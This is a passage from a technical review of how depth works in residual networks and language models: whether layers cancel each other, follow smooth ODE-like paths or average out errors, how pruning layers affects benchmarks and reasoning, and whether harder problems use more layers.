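They also examined which parts of an update the next layer cancels. For a small change to a layer's input, they calculated how much of that change the layer's update adds or subtracts. A value of −1 means that the layer removes the change, 0 means that it leaves the change alone, and a positive value means that it strengthens the change. In the directions that contributed most to the preceding update, the values clustered around −1 and +0.5. Where neighbouring layers did not cancel each other, the values clustered around 0. The next layer therefore removes some parts of the update and strengthens others, rather than just shrinking the whole update. The 50 directions examined for each update account for only a little over 15 per cent of its variance,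 so much of the update may behave differently.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the wrong ones. Consistent with this, cancellation in Llama 3.1 8B was more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text, than on words such as "sustainability". It also became more frequent later in long texts. But they did not test the idea directly, and nobody has shown that the cancelled parts are wrong candidates.

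Layers whose updates partly cancel can still be doing iterative inference if each step overshoots. Suppose the correct value is 0, the current estimate is 1, and each step subtracts 1.2 times the estimate. The estimates are then 1, −0.2 and 0.04. They converge quickly, even though the second update (+0.24) partly reverses the first (−1.2). Every second update points in the same direction, which would also fit the positive cosines between some layers further apart.

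The steps might be too long because each layer normalises its input, which removes information about the state's length. A layer could then add too much, and the next would remove the excess. Patrawala and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because the cancellation is selective and also occurs in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise differently. They leave open whether the cancellation is an efficient way to compute or an inefficiency caused by the architecture. If changing the architecture reduced the cancellation and lowered the loss, that would suggest that the layers had been wasting some of their work.

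## Do more layers follow a smooth path or average out errors?

Measurements on language models fit error averaging somewhat better than a single smooth path, but much of the evidence is indirect. Most layers turn the hidden state by a small angle, which is smaller in deeper models, and successive updates point in nearly unrelated directions. Averaging would produce both results, but on a smooth path successive updates would point in similar directions. Both accounts can also be true, because many noisy layers can together trace a smooth path.

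### Layers as steps of a differential equation

An ordinary differential equation gives the direction and speed of a moving point at every moment. The simplest way to follow one on a computer, Euler's method, is to move in a straight line for a short time, look up the new direction and repeat. A residual network does the same if each update carries a factor of $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers:

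$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \frac{1}{L}\, f(h_l, \theta_l)$$

Here $\theta_l$ stands for the layer's weights. Depth corresponds to time, and a deeper network takes more, shorter steps along the same path.

Shorter steps alone don't guarantee that a network follows a smooth path, as Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) showed in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* The layers must also change gradually with depth. Suppose successive layers have weights of +1, −1, +1 and so on, and $f$ is the square of the weight. Each of the $L$ layers then adds $1/L$ to the state, moving it by 1 in total. On a continuous path, the weight moves steadily between +1 and −1, passing through zero, so the state moves by only 1/3. The gap of 2/3 remains however many layers the network has.

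Sander and colleagues proved that in networks with purely linear layers, training keeps neighbouring layers close if they start close and the initial loss is small. Nonlinear layers don't always behave this way. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021), Cohen, Cont and colleagues trained simple networks with up to about 10,000 layers. The weights varied smoothly from layer to layer with the tanh activation function, but with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, they had a substantial random part on top of a smooth trend. These networks had hidden states of only 10 or 25 numbers.

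Image networks of ordinary depth may also take steps that are too long. If a network follows a path in short steps, running it backwards from the final state recovers the earlier states, so they don't have to be stored. Sander and colleagues tried this on the 23-layer resolution stage of a ResNet-101, and training on ImageNet failed. The failure is weak evidence about smoothness, because their bound on the recovery error depends on the size of the updates, not on how gradually the layers change. The method did work for fine-tuning a network with 100 layers per stage that started from shared weights. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 73.1 to 75.1 per cent.

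### How fast each mechanism lowers the loss

On the averaging account, which grew partly out of experiments in 2016 that deleted layers from residual networks, each layer makes a rough attempt at the whole change and contributes a small share of it. If the state must change by $T$ and layer $l$ makes an error $\varepsilon_l$, the layers together add

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{T+\varepsilon_l}{L} = T + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\varepsilon_l$$

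If the errors are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, their sum has variance $L\sigma^2$. Dividing by $L^2$ gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/L$. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error in the final state, so the extra loss is proportional to $1/L$.

If the layers follow a smooth path, each one adds some error because it takes a straight step while the path curves. During a step of length $1/L$, the correct direction changes by an amount proportional to $1/L$, so the step ends about $1/L^2$ away from the curve. If the errors of all $L$ steps are independent, the total error is about $\sqrt{L}$ times the error of one step, or $\sqrt{L}\times 1/L^2 = 1/L^{3/2}$. The extra loss is proportional to its square, $1/L^3$. Doubling the depth would therefore cut the extra loss to an eighth, compared with a half for averaging.

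Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, derive these rates and two others:

| Mechanism | Error per layer | Total error | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, independent errors | $1/L$ | $1/L^{1/2}$ | $1/L$ |
| Smooth path, converged, independent errors | $1/L^2$ | $1/L^{3/2}$ | $1/L^3$ |
| Smooth path, converged, errors all in one direction | $1/L^2$ | $1/L$ | $1/L^2$ |
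| Smooth path, training unfinished, independent errors | $1/L$ | $1/L^{1/2}$ | $1/L$ |

The last row complicates the comparison. If the layers haven't yet learned their steps properly, a smooth path gives the same rate as averaging.

### How far each layer turns the state

Liu and colleagues ran about 2 million tokens of web text through Pythia models and measured the angle between each token's hidden states before and after every layer. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers each turned the state by close to 90 degrees, while each layer between them turned it by roughly 26 degrees. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) also reports that in open language models the final layer turns the state more than the middle layers do.

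If each layer built a new level of abstraction, simple tokens should stop changing early while others continued. To look for this, Liu and colleagues treated each token's 24 angles as a vector and reduced the vectors to their two main components. The tokens formed two clusters. The larger cluster contained 99.6 per cent of the tokens and lay near an ideal profile of equal turns throughout the middle layers. The other 0.4 per cent stopped turning early, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents.

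If a state turns by about the same amount at each layer, that doesn't mean every layer contributes equally to the prediction. Gupta and colleagues found that common words become the top prediction in much earlier layers than nouns and verbs do, and a state can keep turning after its top prediction has settled. The fact that states don't stop turning early is therefore only moderate evidence against distinct levels of processing.

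A second test compares models of different depths. Across the Pythia models, the average angle by which the middle layers turned the state fell roughly as $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, while the first and last layers still turned it by large angles. Qwen2.5 and OPT models gave broadly similar results, except that OPT's last layer turned the state less. If extra layers added new levels, the early layers of a deep model should turn the state about as far as those of a shallow one. Models in these families also differ in width, so depth may not be the only cause.

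Neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated in direction. On a smooth path, they should become nearly parallel as the steps get shorter, so this result favours averaging.

### A faster fall than unrelated updates would give

Both mechanisms predict an angle proportional to $1/L$, because each layer makes $1/L$ of a fixed total change. The angle falls more slowly in the baseline, where each layer adds an equal, unrelated update to a running sum. There, the tangent of the angle between layers $l$ and $l+1$ is $1/\sqrt{l}$, so the average over the middle layers falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$. Going from 12 to 24 layers would reduce the average angle from 26 to 19 degrees, whereas a $1/L$ rate would reduce it to 13.

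The baseline's turns also shrink from layer to layer, whereas the measured turns were even. The baseline's turns would be nearly even too if the starting state were long compared with the updates. But if networks of every depth move the state equally far from its starting point, each unrelated update must shrink as $1/\sqrt{L}$, which brings back the slower rate.

*Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) shows that independent random weights, with updates scaled by $1/\sqrt{L}$, lead to a stochastic differential equation, whose path stays jagged however short the steps become. It also shows that weights that vary smoothly with depth, with updates scaled by $1/L$, lead to an ordinary differential equation, whose path is smooth.

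The measured angles therefore count against pure accumulation, but they are also hard to reconcile with completely unrelated updates. If unrelated updates shrank as $1/L$, their sum would shrink as $1/\sqrt{L}$, so the middle layers of deeper models would change the state less overall. A small shared component would prevent this. If every pair of updates has a cosine of 0.1, $L$ updates of length $1/L$ have a total length of at least 0.32 at any depth, compared with 0.20 for 24 unrelated updates and 0.10 for 96. Averaging predicts updates like these, with a small part pointing towards the target and a larger part that is error.

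### Fitting the loss of Chinchilla models

The two mechanisms predict different rates for the loss, so Liu and colleagues looked for the rate in data reconstructed from the Chinchilla study of 2022, which trained language models of many sizes. They assumed that width, depth and data each add a separate term:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + E$$

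Here $m$ is the length of the hidden state, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ is the loss that no model can avoid. After discarding the 40 runs with the highest loss, they fitted the formula's seven constants to the remaining 203. The depth exponent $\alpha_L$ was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when they left out the first and last layers, which seem to do something different. The fitted formula's average error was 0.4 per cent of the actual loss, and it was equally accurate on runs held out from the fit.

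The estimate of 1.2 is nominally six standard errors below the 3 expected for a converged smooth path, but Chinchilla didn't vary depth on its own. Liu and colleagues found that depth grew roughly as $m^{0.67}$ in these models. Along that curve, the fitted depth term falls as $m^{-0.80}$ and the width term as $m^{-0.98}$. These are nearly the same shape, so the fit can separate the two terms only through models that depart from the curve.

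The uncertainty in the depth exponent is also unclear. Refitting the formula to 200 random resamples of the runs gave an exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Resampling should give a value and an error close to those of the main estimate, but here both differed. Training models that differ only in depth would be a much better test.

### Training shallow networks to copy a deep one

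Liu and colleagues also built small networks in which they could choose the path, using only feed-forward layers with residual additions. A 128-layer "teacher" turned random inputs into probabilities for 128 possible outputs, and "students" with 6 to 48 layers learned to reproduce those probabilities.

In one version, every teacher layer had the same weights, so the teacher's hidden state followed a smooth path. In the other, each layer had independent random weights, and the hidden state followed a random walk. A shallow student can't reproduce each step of that walk, but it can learn the overall change in the state.

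The researchers also tried a student whose layers first estimate the state half a step ahead and compute the update from there. This is a more accurate way to follow a curve, but it should give no advantage to layers that merely average their errors. The depth exponents agreed:

| Teacher | Ordinary student | Student with a half-step estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights in every layer | about 3 | about 4 (predicted: 5) |
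| Independent weights | about 1 | about 1 |

The students trained on the independent teacher also resembled language models internally. Their layers each rotated the hidden state by a similar angle, on average proportional to $1/L$, and the updates from neighbouring layers were nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues conclude that inverse depth scaling in language models probably comes from averaging out errors.

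Two other results from the same experiments weaken that conclusion. With the smooth teacher, the exponent started near 1 and reached 3 only late in training. When the teacher's probabilities were peaked on a few outputs, training was so slow that the exponent stayed near 1. Language models often have to learn peaked probabilities too, so their exponent could also come from layers that follow a smooth path but haven't finished training.

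Neighbouring updates pointed in more similar directions in students of the smooth teacher than in students of the independent one, but they were still far from parallel. The weak correlation in language models therefore counts less against the smooth-path account than it first appears to. The lack of attention in the experiment also matters, because attention lets a layer use what earlier layers have written to other tokens.

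### A smooth path made of noisy layers

*The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) shows that averaging and a smooth path can also occur together. In its theory, each layer starts with independent random weights and contributes in proportion to $1/L$. Over any short stretch of a very deep network, the random parts of the updates largely cancel, so at the start of training the network passes its input through nearly unchanged. Training then gives the updates a shared part that does not cancel, and the state follows a smooth path set by the average update at each depth.

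With $M$ neurons or attention heads per layer, Chizat proves that after a fixed number of training steps the output differs from that of the infinitely deep network by at most an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{LM}}$$

The first term comes from taking finite steps and the second from imperfect averaging. The formula treats the length of the hidden state as fixed. Gibson and Reisinger (2026) track that length in *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets* and prove that noise affects the output less than it affects the hidden states, because the output depends on only a few directions. This means the output can be accurate even when the hidden states follow a jagged path.

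If the infinitely deep network had the lowest possible loss, the extra loss would be the square of this error. The finite steps would contribute about $1/L^2$ and the noise about $1/(LM)$. At a fixed width, the extra loss of a deep enough network would therefore fall in proportion to $1/L$, even though the network follows a smooth path on average. Current language models may not be deep enough for this. They have thousands of neurons per layer and far fewer layers, so the noise term is larger only if its constant is large.

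Some evidence from language models suggests that layers change gradually with depth. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, calculated how each layer's update responds to small changes in its input. In more than 30 trained models, different layers responded most strongly to changes in similar directions. In Pythia, this agreement grew during training and became strongest between adjacent layers. If every layer estimated the same overall change, we would not expect the agreement to weaken between layers that are farther apart.

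The same study measured how straight the path of hidden states is by rescaling every update to length 1, adding the updates up, and dividing the number of layers, $L$, by the length of the sum. The score is 1 for a straight line and $\sqrt{L}$ for perpendicular updates. Trained models averaged 4.25, compared with 6.54 for models with random weights. In a 43-layer network, unrelated updates would score 6.56, and a score of 4.25 would require an average cosine of only about 0.03 between updates. Training straightens the path, but most of each update is still not along the overall direction.

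### Groups of layers with different jobs

Layers can average out errors even if they don't all have the same function. Liu and colleagues accept that layers may form groups with different functions, though they reject the idea that each added layer handles its own level of abstraction. Adding layers would then enlarge the groups and reduce the error within each one.

They illustrate this with causal tracing, a method for finding which hidden states carry a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", Pythia-12B should predict "Seattle", but adding noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle" makes the prediction fail. The researchers then restored one hidden state at a time to its value from the run without noise and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

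Restoring a state recovered the answer's probability at the Space Needle tokens in earlier layers and at "downtown" in later ones. Liu and colleagues infer that the earlier group of layers retrieves facts about the Space Needle and the later group extracts the city. In a comparison with published results for three other models, the groups seemed to span more layers in deeper models. Within each group, the recovered probability fluctuated from layer to layer without a clear trend. They take this as a sign that the layers in a group do noisy, redundant work.

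The two regions support the idea of distinct jobs more strongly than the fluctuations support averaging. The residual stream carries information forward, so restoring the state after any of several layers can help even if only one of them computed the information. The test also used only one sentence and one fixed sample of noise. The researchers tried five smaller Pythia models, but those gave "Seattle" a negligible probability even without noise.

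### Why attention might lead to averaging

In October 2026, three of the same researchers and a new lead author studied attention, which the earlier work had left out. In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a retrieval task. Each context held many inputs with numerical labels, and the network had to find the two inputs most similar to a query and return their average label.

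Ordinary attention uses a nonlinear function, softmax, that can put nearly all the weight on a few tokens, whereas linear attention can't fully ignore irrelevant tokens. On this task, the loss with linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax, the loss kept falling towards a much lower floor, and its excess over that floor shrank roughly as $1/L$ for every data distribution tested.

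The layers in this network don't build on each other's results. They all read the same unchanged context, and the output is the average of their separate predictions. Let $A$ be the average squared error of a single layer and $C$ the average product of two different layers' errors. Expanding the square of the average error gives

$$\text{loss} = C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

$C$ is the error that the layers share, which averaging can't remove. If $A$ is 5 and $C$ is 1, the loss is 5 with one layer, 2 with four and 1.25 with sixteen. Peng and colleagues point out that the equation alone doesn't imply inverse depth scaling, because $A$ and $C$ could change as layers are added. In their experiments, both $C$ and $A-C$ levelled off.

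They suggest that the layers' errors differ because no single rule for directing attention suits every context. Across 10,240 new contexts, a one-layer network chose tokens slightly more accurately in its best contexts than a 256-layer network did in its own best contexts, but much less accurately in its worst.

The experiment gives a plausible reason why layers would average out errors, but its design forces them to work in parallel. In a version closer to a language model, each layer received the results of earlier layers, and the loss still fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth over the depths tested. When the network had to average sixteen labels instead of two, the exponent was between 0.79 and 0.88 rather than about 1. Once the context tokens could also exchange information, the loss on the sixteen-label task soon stopped improving with depth, while the loss on the two-label task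 still fell roughly as $1/L$.

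## Do later layers depend on the results of earlier ones?

In language models, layers in the second half of the network depend much less on one another's results than layers in the first half do. Yet deleting a few layers can ruin a model's arithmetic, coding and long chains of reasoning while barely changing its scores on multiple-choice tests. Image networks with residual connections tolerate the loss or rearrangement of several layers, but their accuracy falls as more layers are removed or moved.

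### Many paths through one network

Similarity scores can't show whether a later layer needs what an earlier one computed. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested this by altering trained networks. They began by writing out the running sum in full. For two layers it is

$$h_2 = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1\big(h_0 + F_0(h_0)\big)$$

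At each layer the signal can go through $F$ or around it, so a network of $n$ layers has $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting a layer removes half of them. A plain network has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

The paths do not contribute separately, however. $F_1$ receives the sum of $h_0$ and $F_0(h_0)$, and because $F_1$ is nonlinear, its output can't be divided into a part from each term. For example, it might respond only when both are present.

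Veit and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 (54 layers) on CIFAR-10. Deleting any one layer made no noticeable difference to accuracy, except for modest losses at the layers that change resolution. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer version of VGG, a plain convolutional network, reduced accuracy to chance. The contrast shows how much the running sum protects a network against losing a layer. It is weaker evidence that VGG's layers do more distinct work, because VGG has no running sum to carry earlier results past the deleted layer, so the next layer receives input unlike any it received in training.

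When Veit and colleagues deleted ten random layers, the error rose from about 6 to about 20 per cent, and deleting twenty did severe damage. The error also rose smoothly as they swapped more pairs of layers. They compare the network to an ensemble, a group of models whose averaged prediction gets slightly worse with each member removed. Layers that each make a small correction to a shared estimate could produce the same smooth decline. The swaps are the stronger evidence against strict dependence, since a layer that depended on another's result should fail when it runs before that layer. But the swaps left out the layers that change resolution, so they didn't test whether the order of the resolution stages matters.

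Training seems to rely mainly on short paths. The gradient reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially with the number of layers on a path, and almost all of it came from paths through 5 to 17 layers, which make up only 0.45 per cent of the total. Deletion mostly spares such paths. The share of paths through $x$ layers that survives the deletion of $d$ layers is

$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}$$

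Removing 10 of 54 layers leaves 34 per cent of the five-layer paths intact, compared with 10 per cent of the ten-layer paths and 0.04 per cent of the 27-layer paths. Veit and colleagues also trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen layers active in each batch. Its error was 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent for ordinary training, so the network could learn the task without its longest chains of layers. Even in a chain of 17 layers, though, many layers can still build on earlier ones.

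### Deleting the most similar layers of a language model

Researchers have used similarity to decide which layers of a language model to delete, a procedure called pruning. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, defined a layer's "block influence" as one minus the average cosine between a token's states before and after it:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l\cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert}\right]$$

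Llama 2 13B kept 92 per cent of its average score over 13 benchmarks after the 10 lowest-scoring of its 40 layers were deleted without retraining. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 55.0 to 54.7 according to the main results, though the paper's introduction gives the second figure as 52.2.

The averages hid a collapse in the smaller models' scores on XSum, a test of writing short summaries. After losing about a quarter of their parameters, Llama 2 7B fell from 19.4 to 0.7 and Baichuan2-7B from 20.8 to 0.04. Although late layers were generally redundant, deleting the last one from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4, mostly because of the loss of its feed-forward part.

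Gromov and colleagues deleted a run of consecutive layers whose input and output were separated by a small angular distance, then briefly fine-tuned the model to repair the mismatch this created. They expected late layers to be easier to remove, since deleting an early one changes the input of every layer after it. In the Llama 2 models, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat until they had removed about half the layers, then fell to the level of random guessing. In the Qwen models, it fell when they had removed about 20 per cent. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, fell as soon as they removed any layers from Llama 2 70B.

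After fine-tuning, deleting the deepest layers except the last worked almost as well as using similarity to choose which layers to delete. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *CRaSh*, had earlier grouped the layers of OPT-1.3B by CKA and reported that deleting layers within a group kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deleting layers at even intervals. They tested this on a single short text. On benchmarks, before fine-tuning and without reusing the remaining layers, deletion by group did better on three tasks, worse on four and the same on one.

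### What multiple-choice tests miss

The way researchers score a model affects which layers seem to matter. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU in several ways. When they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, mainly the earliest deletions hurt performance. When the model had to write its answer, deleting middle and late layers also caused substantial losses.

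On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B was especially sensitive to the loss of a few layers, including 6, 23 and 35, and its accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Layer 35 is the model's last, so deleting it may harm the written output in general, not just the reasoning.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, looked for the skills that models lose when layers are deleted. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Deleting single layers near the middle sharply reduced accuracy, even though the model didn't have to write out any reasoning. In Qwen2.5-7B, deleting layer 23 caused many more unbalanced parentheses in code. Deleting single layers affected summaries of news articles much less than maths or code.

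Fine-tuning did not fully restore these skills. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of pruned models on GSM8K solutions generated by the original models. Llama's score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1 to 65.2 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent, and Mistral's reached only 11.3 per cent, compared with 46.1 per cent. Much longer retraining might do better, though a Llama model with half its layers removed still scored only 23.9 per cent after training on about 94 billion tokens and further fine-tuning.

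Removing layers harms long reasoning even more. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) let models reason for 512 to 8,192 tokens before answering. The original Qwen3-8B benefited from longer reasoning, but with two or three layers removed, its performance tended to level off. The pruned models often repeated a deduction or kept expressing doubt about an answer they had already checked. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 worked solutions did not restore the benefit of longer reasoning.

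This fragility may come from errors accumulating over long answers, even if the deleted layers don't specialise in reasoning. Suppose a deletion causes an average of one unrecoverable mistake per 1,000 tokens. Then 82 per cent of 200-token answers would avoid such a mistake, but only 0.03 per cent of 8,000-token answers would. The single-token arithmetic test is better evidence of a lost ability because errors can't accumulate over one token. Gromov and colleagues also found that MMLU scores stayed robust to pruning when the model wrote out its reasoning first, so generating more text doesn't always expose the damage.

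### Skipping one layer and measuring the rest

Benchmark scores show whether a deletion matters, but not which later layers it disturbs. Csordás and colleagues measured this in Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. They ran each problem once normally and once with layer $s$ skipped, so that the next layer received the old state unchanged. All later layers then recomputed their updates. For each later layer $l$, the effect of the skip was

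$$e_{s,l} = \frac{\lVert F_l(h_l) - F_l(\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert F_l(h_l)\rVert}$$

where $\bar h_l$ is the hidden state in the run with the skip. A value of 0 means that layer $l$ adds exactly what it would have added anyway, and a value of 1 means that its update has changed by as much as its own length. The researchers took the largest value over all tokens and problems, so that they wouldn't miss a layer that others use only occasionally.

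Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed later layers' updates considerably, but skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The late layers were still about as important for the model's predictions as the early ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers work largely independently, each adjusting the next-token prediction.

In a second version of the test, the researchers checked whether later tokens use the results of late layers. They skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely changed anything, except for a few of the top layers. This is the clearest evidence that most late layers don't compute intermediate results for reuse.

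Part of the decline with depth occurs because the running sum grows as layers add to it. In the network of equal, unrelated updates described earlier, the state after $l$ layers is $\sqrt{l}$ times as long as one update. Removing layer 10 changes the next layer's input by 32 per cent of its length, but removing layer 60 changes it by only 13 per cent. Removing a late layer would therefore affect the layers after it less even if all layers used their inputs in the same way. This effect is gradual, so it can't explain the sharp drop that Csordás and colleagues found near the middle.

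They also removed one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread through the layers between them. Most strong effects on later tokens involved only a few pairs of layers, which were sometimes far apart. The researchers liken these pairs to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. An induction head needs an earlier layer to mark each token with the one before it, so the two layers must run in order.

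The division into halves is not universal. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to add information without using what the others had gathered from earlier tokens. The model began combining information across tokens at around layer 40, and from then on seemed to use the results of all the earlier layers. Low dependence among neighbouring early layers can therefore mean that they are gathering information for a later layer to use.

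Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used similar skip tests and found that later computation depended most on the middle layers. To see what those layers contribute, they gave Qwen3 patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. They trained a classifier to recognise the rule from the updates for one set of words, then tested it on the other set. It worked best when it used middle-layer updates, so these updates contain information that later layers could reuse in other contexts, though this doesn't prove that later layers do reuse it.

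*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the same skip test to protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. It finds that early layers usually affect later ones more than late layers do. At 15 billion parameters, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on the rest, and these layers also had very similar representations. Models that don't generate sequences from left to right had a second region of weak effects among the early layers.

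### What a deeper model adds

If extra layers let a model compute new kinds of features, a shallow model's hidden states should predict some of a deeper model's hidden states poorly. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers). For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's hidden state from the smaller model's, and measured the error relative to the norm of the true state.

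The best matches were between layers at about the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model. The researchers conclude that the deeper model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. The result fits that view, but a small relative error can hide a new feature that contributes little to the state's length. The experiment also covered only one pair of models, which differ in width as well as depth.

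Despite this result, extra depth may still be useful. Csordás and colleagues found that, across 132 open base models, deeper models scored better on benchmarks even after accounting for width.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

A problem with more steps might need results from more layers in sequence. To test this, Csordás and colleagues averaged each layer's effects on later layers at later tokens, giving one number $e_l$ per layer, and computed a depth score:

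$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score is 1.9 if four layers have effects of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and 2.5 if all four effects are equal. In tests with 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of facts needed to answer a question.

The depth score is an average position, so it can miss changes in how many layers a model uses. Four layers with effects of 0, 1, 1 and 0 give a score of 2.5, and so do four layers with effects of 1, 1, 1 and 1. A model could therefore use twice as many layers on hard problems, adding both earlier and later ones, without changing its score.

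Hu and colleagues compared tasks, model sizes and types of training using three definitions of effective depth. The first is the switch described earlier, where updates stop opposing the hidden state and start to strengthen it. The other two use the logit lens. The second is the layer where the difference from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the third is the layer where the overlap between the top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B and a version of it that DeepSeek trained on long chains of reasoning. AIME24 is a set of difficult problems from a 2024 high-school maths contest.

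| Definition | Model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates start to strengthen the state | Original | 28 of 48 | 31 | 31 |
| | Long reasoning | 27 | 31 | 31 |
| Difference from final prediction halves | Original | 41 | 41 | 43 |
| | Long reasoning | 41 | 40 | 42 |
| Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 | Original | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| | Long reasoning | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Training on long reasoning made almost no difference to how many layers the models used, and harder tasks made only a small difference. Hu and colleagues infer that models trained on long reasoning reason better because they write more steps, not because they use more layers for each token. Larger models used more layers, but the share of their layers that they used stayed roughly constant.

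The definitions disagree by up to 18 layers, far more than the differences between tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can also be unstable. For DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second definition gives 21 layers on HellaSwag, 2 on GSM8K and 25 on AIME24. These results are good evidence against a large, consistent shift towards later layers, but they can't exclude a small one.

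In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues controlled task difficulty more precisely. Each story in their task describes a chain of two to ten family relations and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". The model must give the correct relation as the next token, so it has to find the answer in a single pass, without writing intermediate steps.

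In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens showed plausible answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Easy problems may need fewer layers, but the model also ends up more confident about easy answers, and a stronger answer can reach the top of the predictions sooner even if the same layers contribute to it.

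Patching experiments avoid that problem. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and then restored one token's original hidden state at one layer. If this brought back the original answer, the restored state still carried the information needed for that answer. In longer stories, this information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer, which suggests that the model began combining relations sooner.

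Fine-tuning on the task made the pattern clearer. The GPT-2 and Pythia models then started combining information earlier and finished later for longer chains, a change that an average position could miss. When the researchers retrained all the weights, the models also reached correct answers later on harder problems, but they lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training.

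Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed such differences because their tasks varied in more than difficulty and their measurements averaged over many tokens. The two sets of results are compatible if pretrained models adjust their depth only slightly. Training can increase the adjustment, but not reliably. Csordás and colleagues found only marginal changes after fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, but small models they trained on arithmetic from scratch did use more layers for later steps of a calculation.

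### Backup layers and self-repair

A network can keep working after a layer is deleted because another layer compensates. Suppose layer 12 supplies a fact, and layer 18 supplies the same fact only when layer 12 hasn't. Deleting either layer alone doesn't change the answer, but deleting both makes it wrong. Both layers would therefore look redundant in tests that delete one layer at a time.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments on language models in which removing one attention layer's contribution caused another attention layer to compensate. This happened even though the models were trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network and might teach it to keep backups. In the same experiments, most removals affected only a small number of later layers, so a network can have both backups and weak dependence between layers.

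*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect for individual attention heads. If a head directly adds 2 to the logit of the correct token, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.5, the rest of the model has repaired 1.5. Over a million tokens of text, many heads in Pythia-1B showed partial repair. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, where no later layer can compensate. The likely cause there is the final normalisation, which rescales the state after the head's contribution disappears.

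Self-repair weakens conclusions based on accuracy after a deletion, including those of Veit and colleagues. It matters less for the finding that late layers hardly affect one another, because a later layer can compensate only by changing its update, and the skip test measures that change. In the first half of the network, however, the test can't distinguish a layer that uses an earlier result from one that compensates for its loss. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer partly restores a removed update, which suggests that some of the apparent dependence is repair.

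Multi-step reasoning within a single pass requires some later layers to use the results of earlier ones, whatever the deletion tests show. In the Mount Fuji example, the layer that retrieves the capital must come after the one that retrieves Japan. Writing out the steps relaxes this requirement, because each written result re-enters the network at the first layer. That would explain how a model could solve harder problems without using more layers per token.

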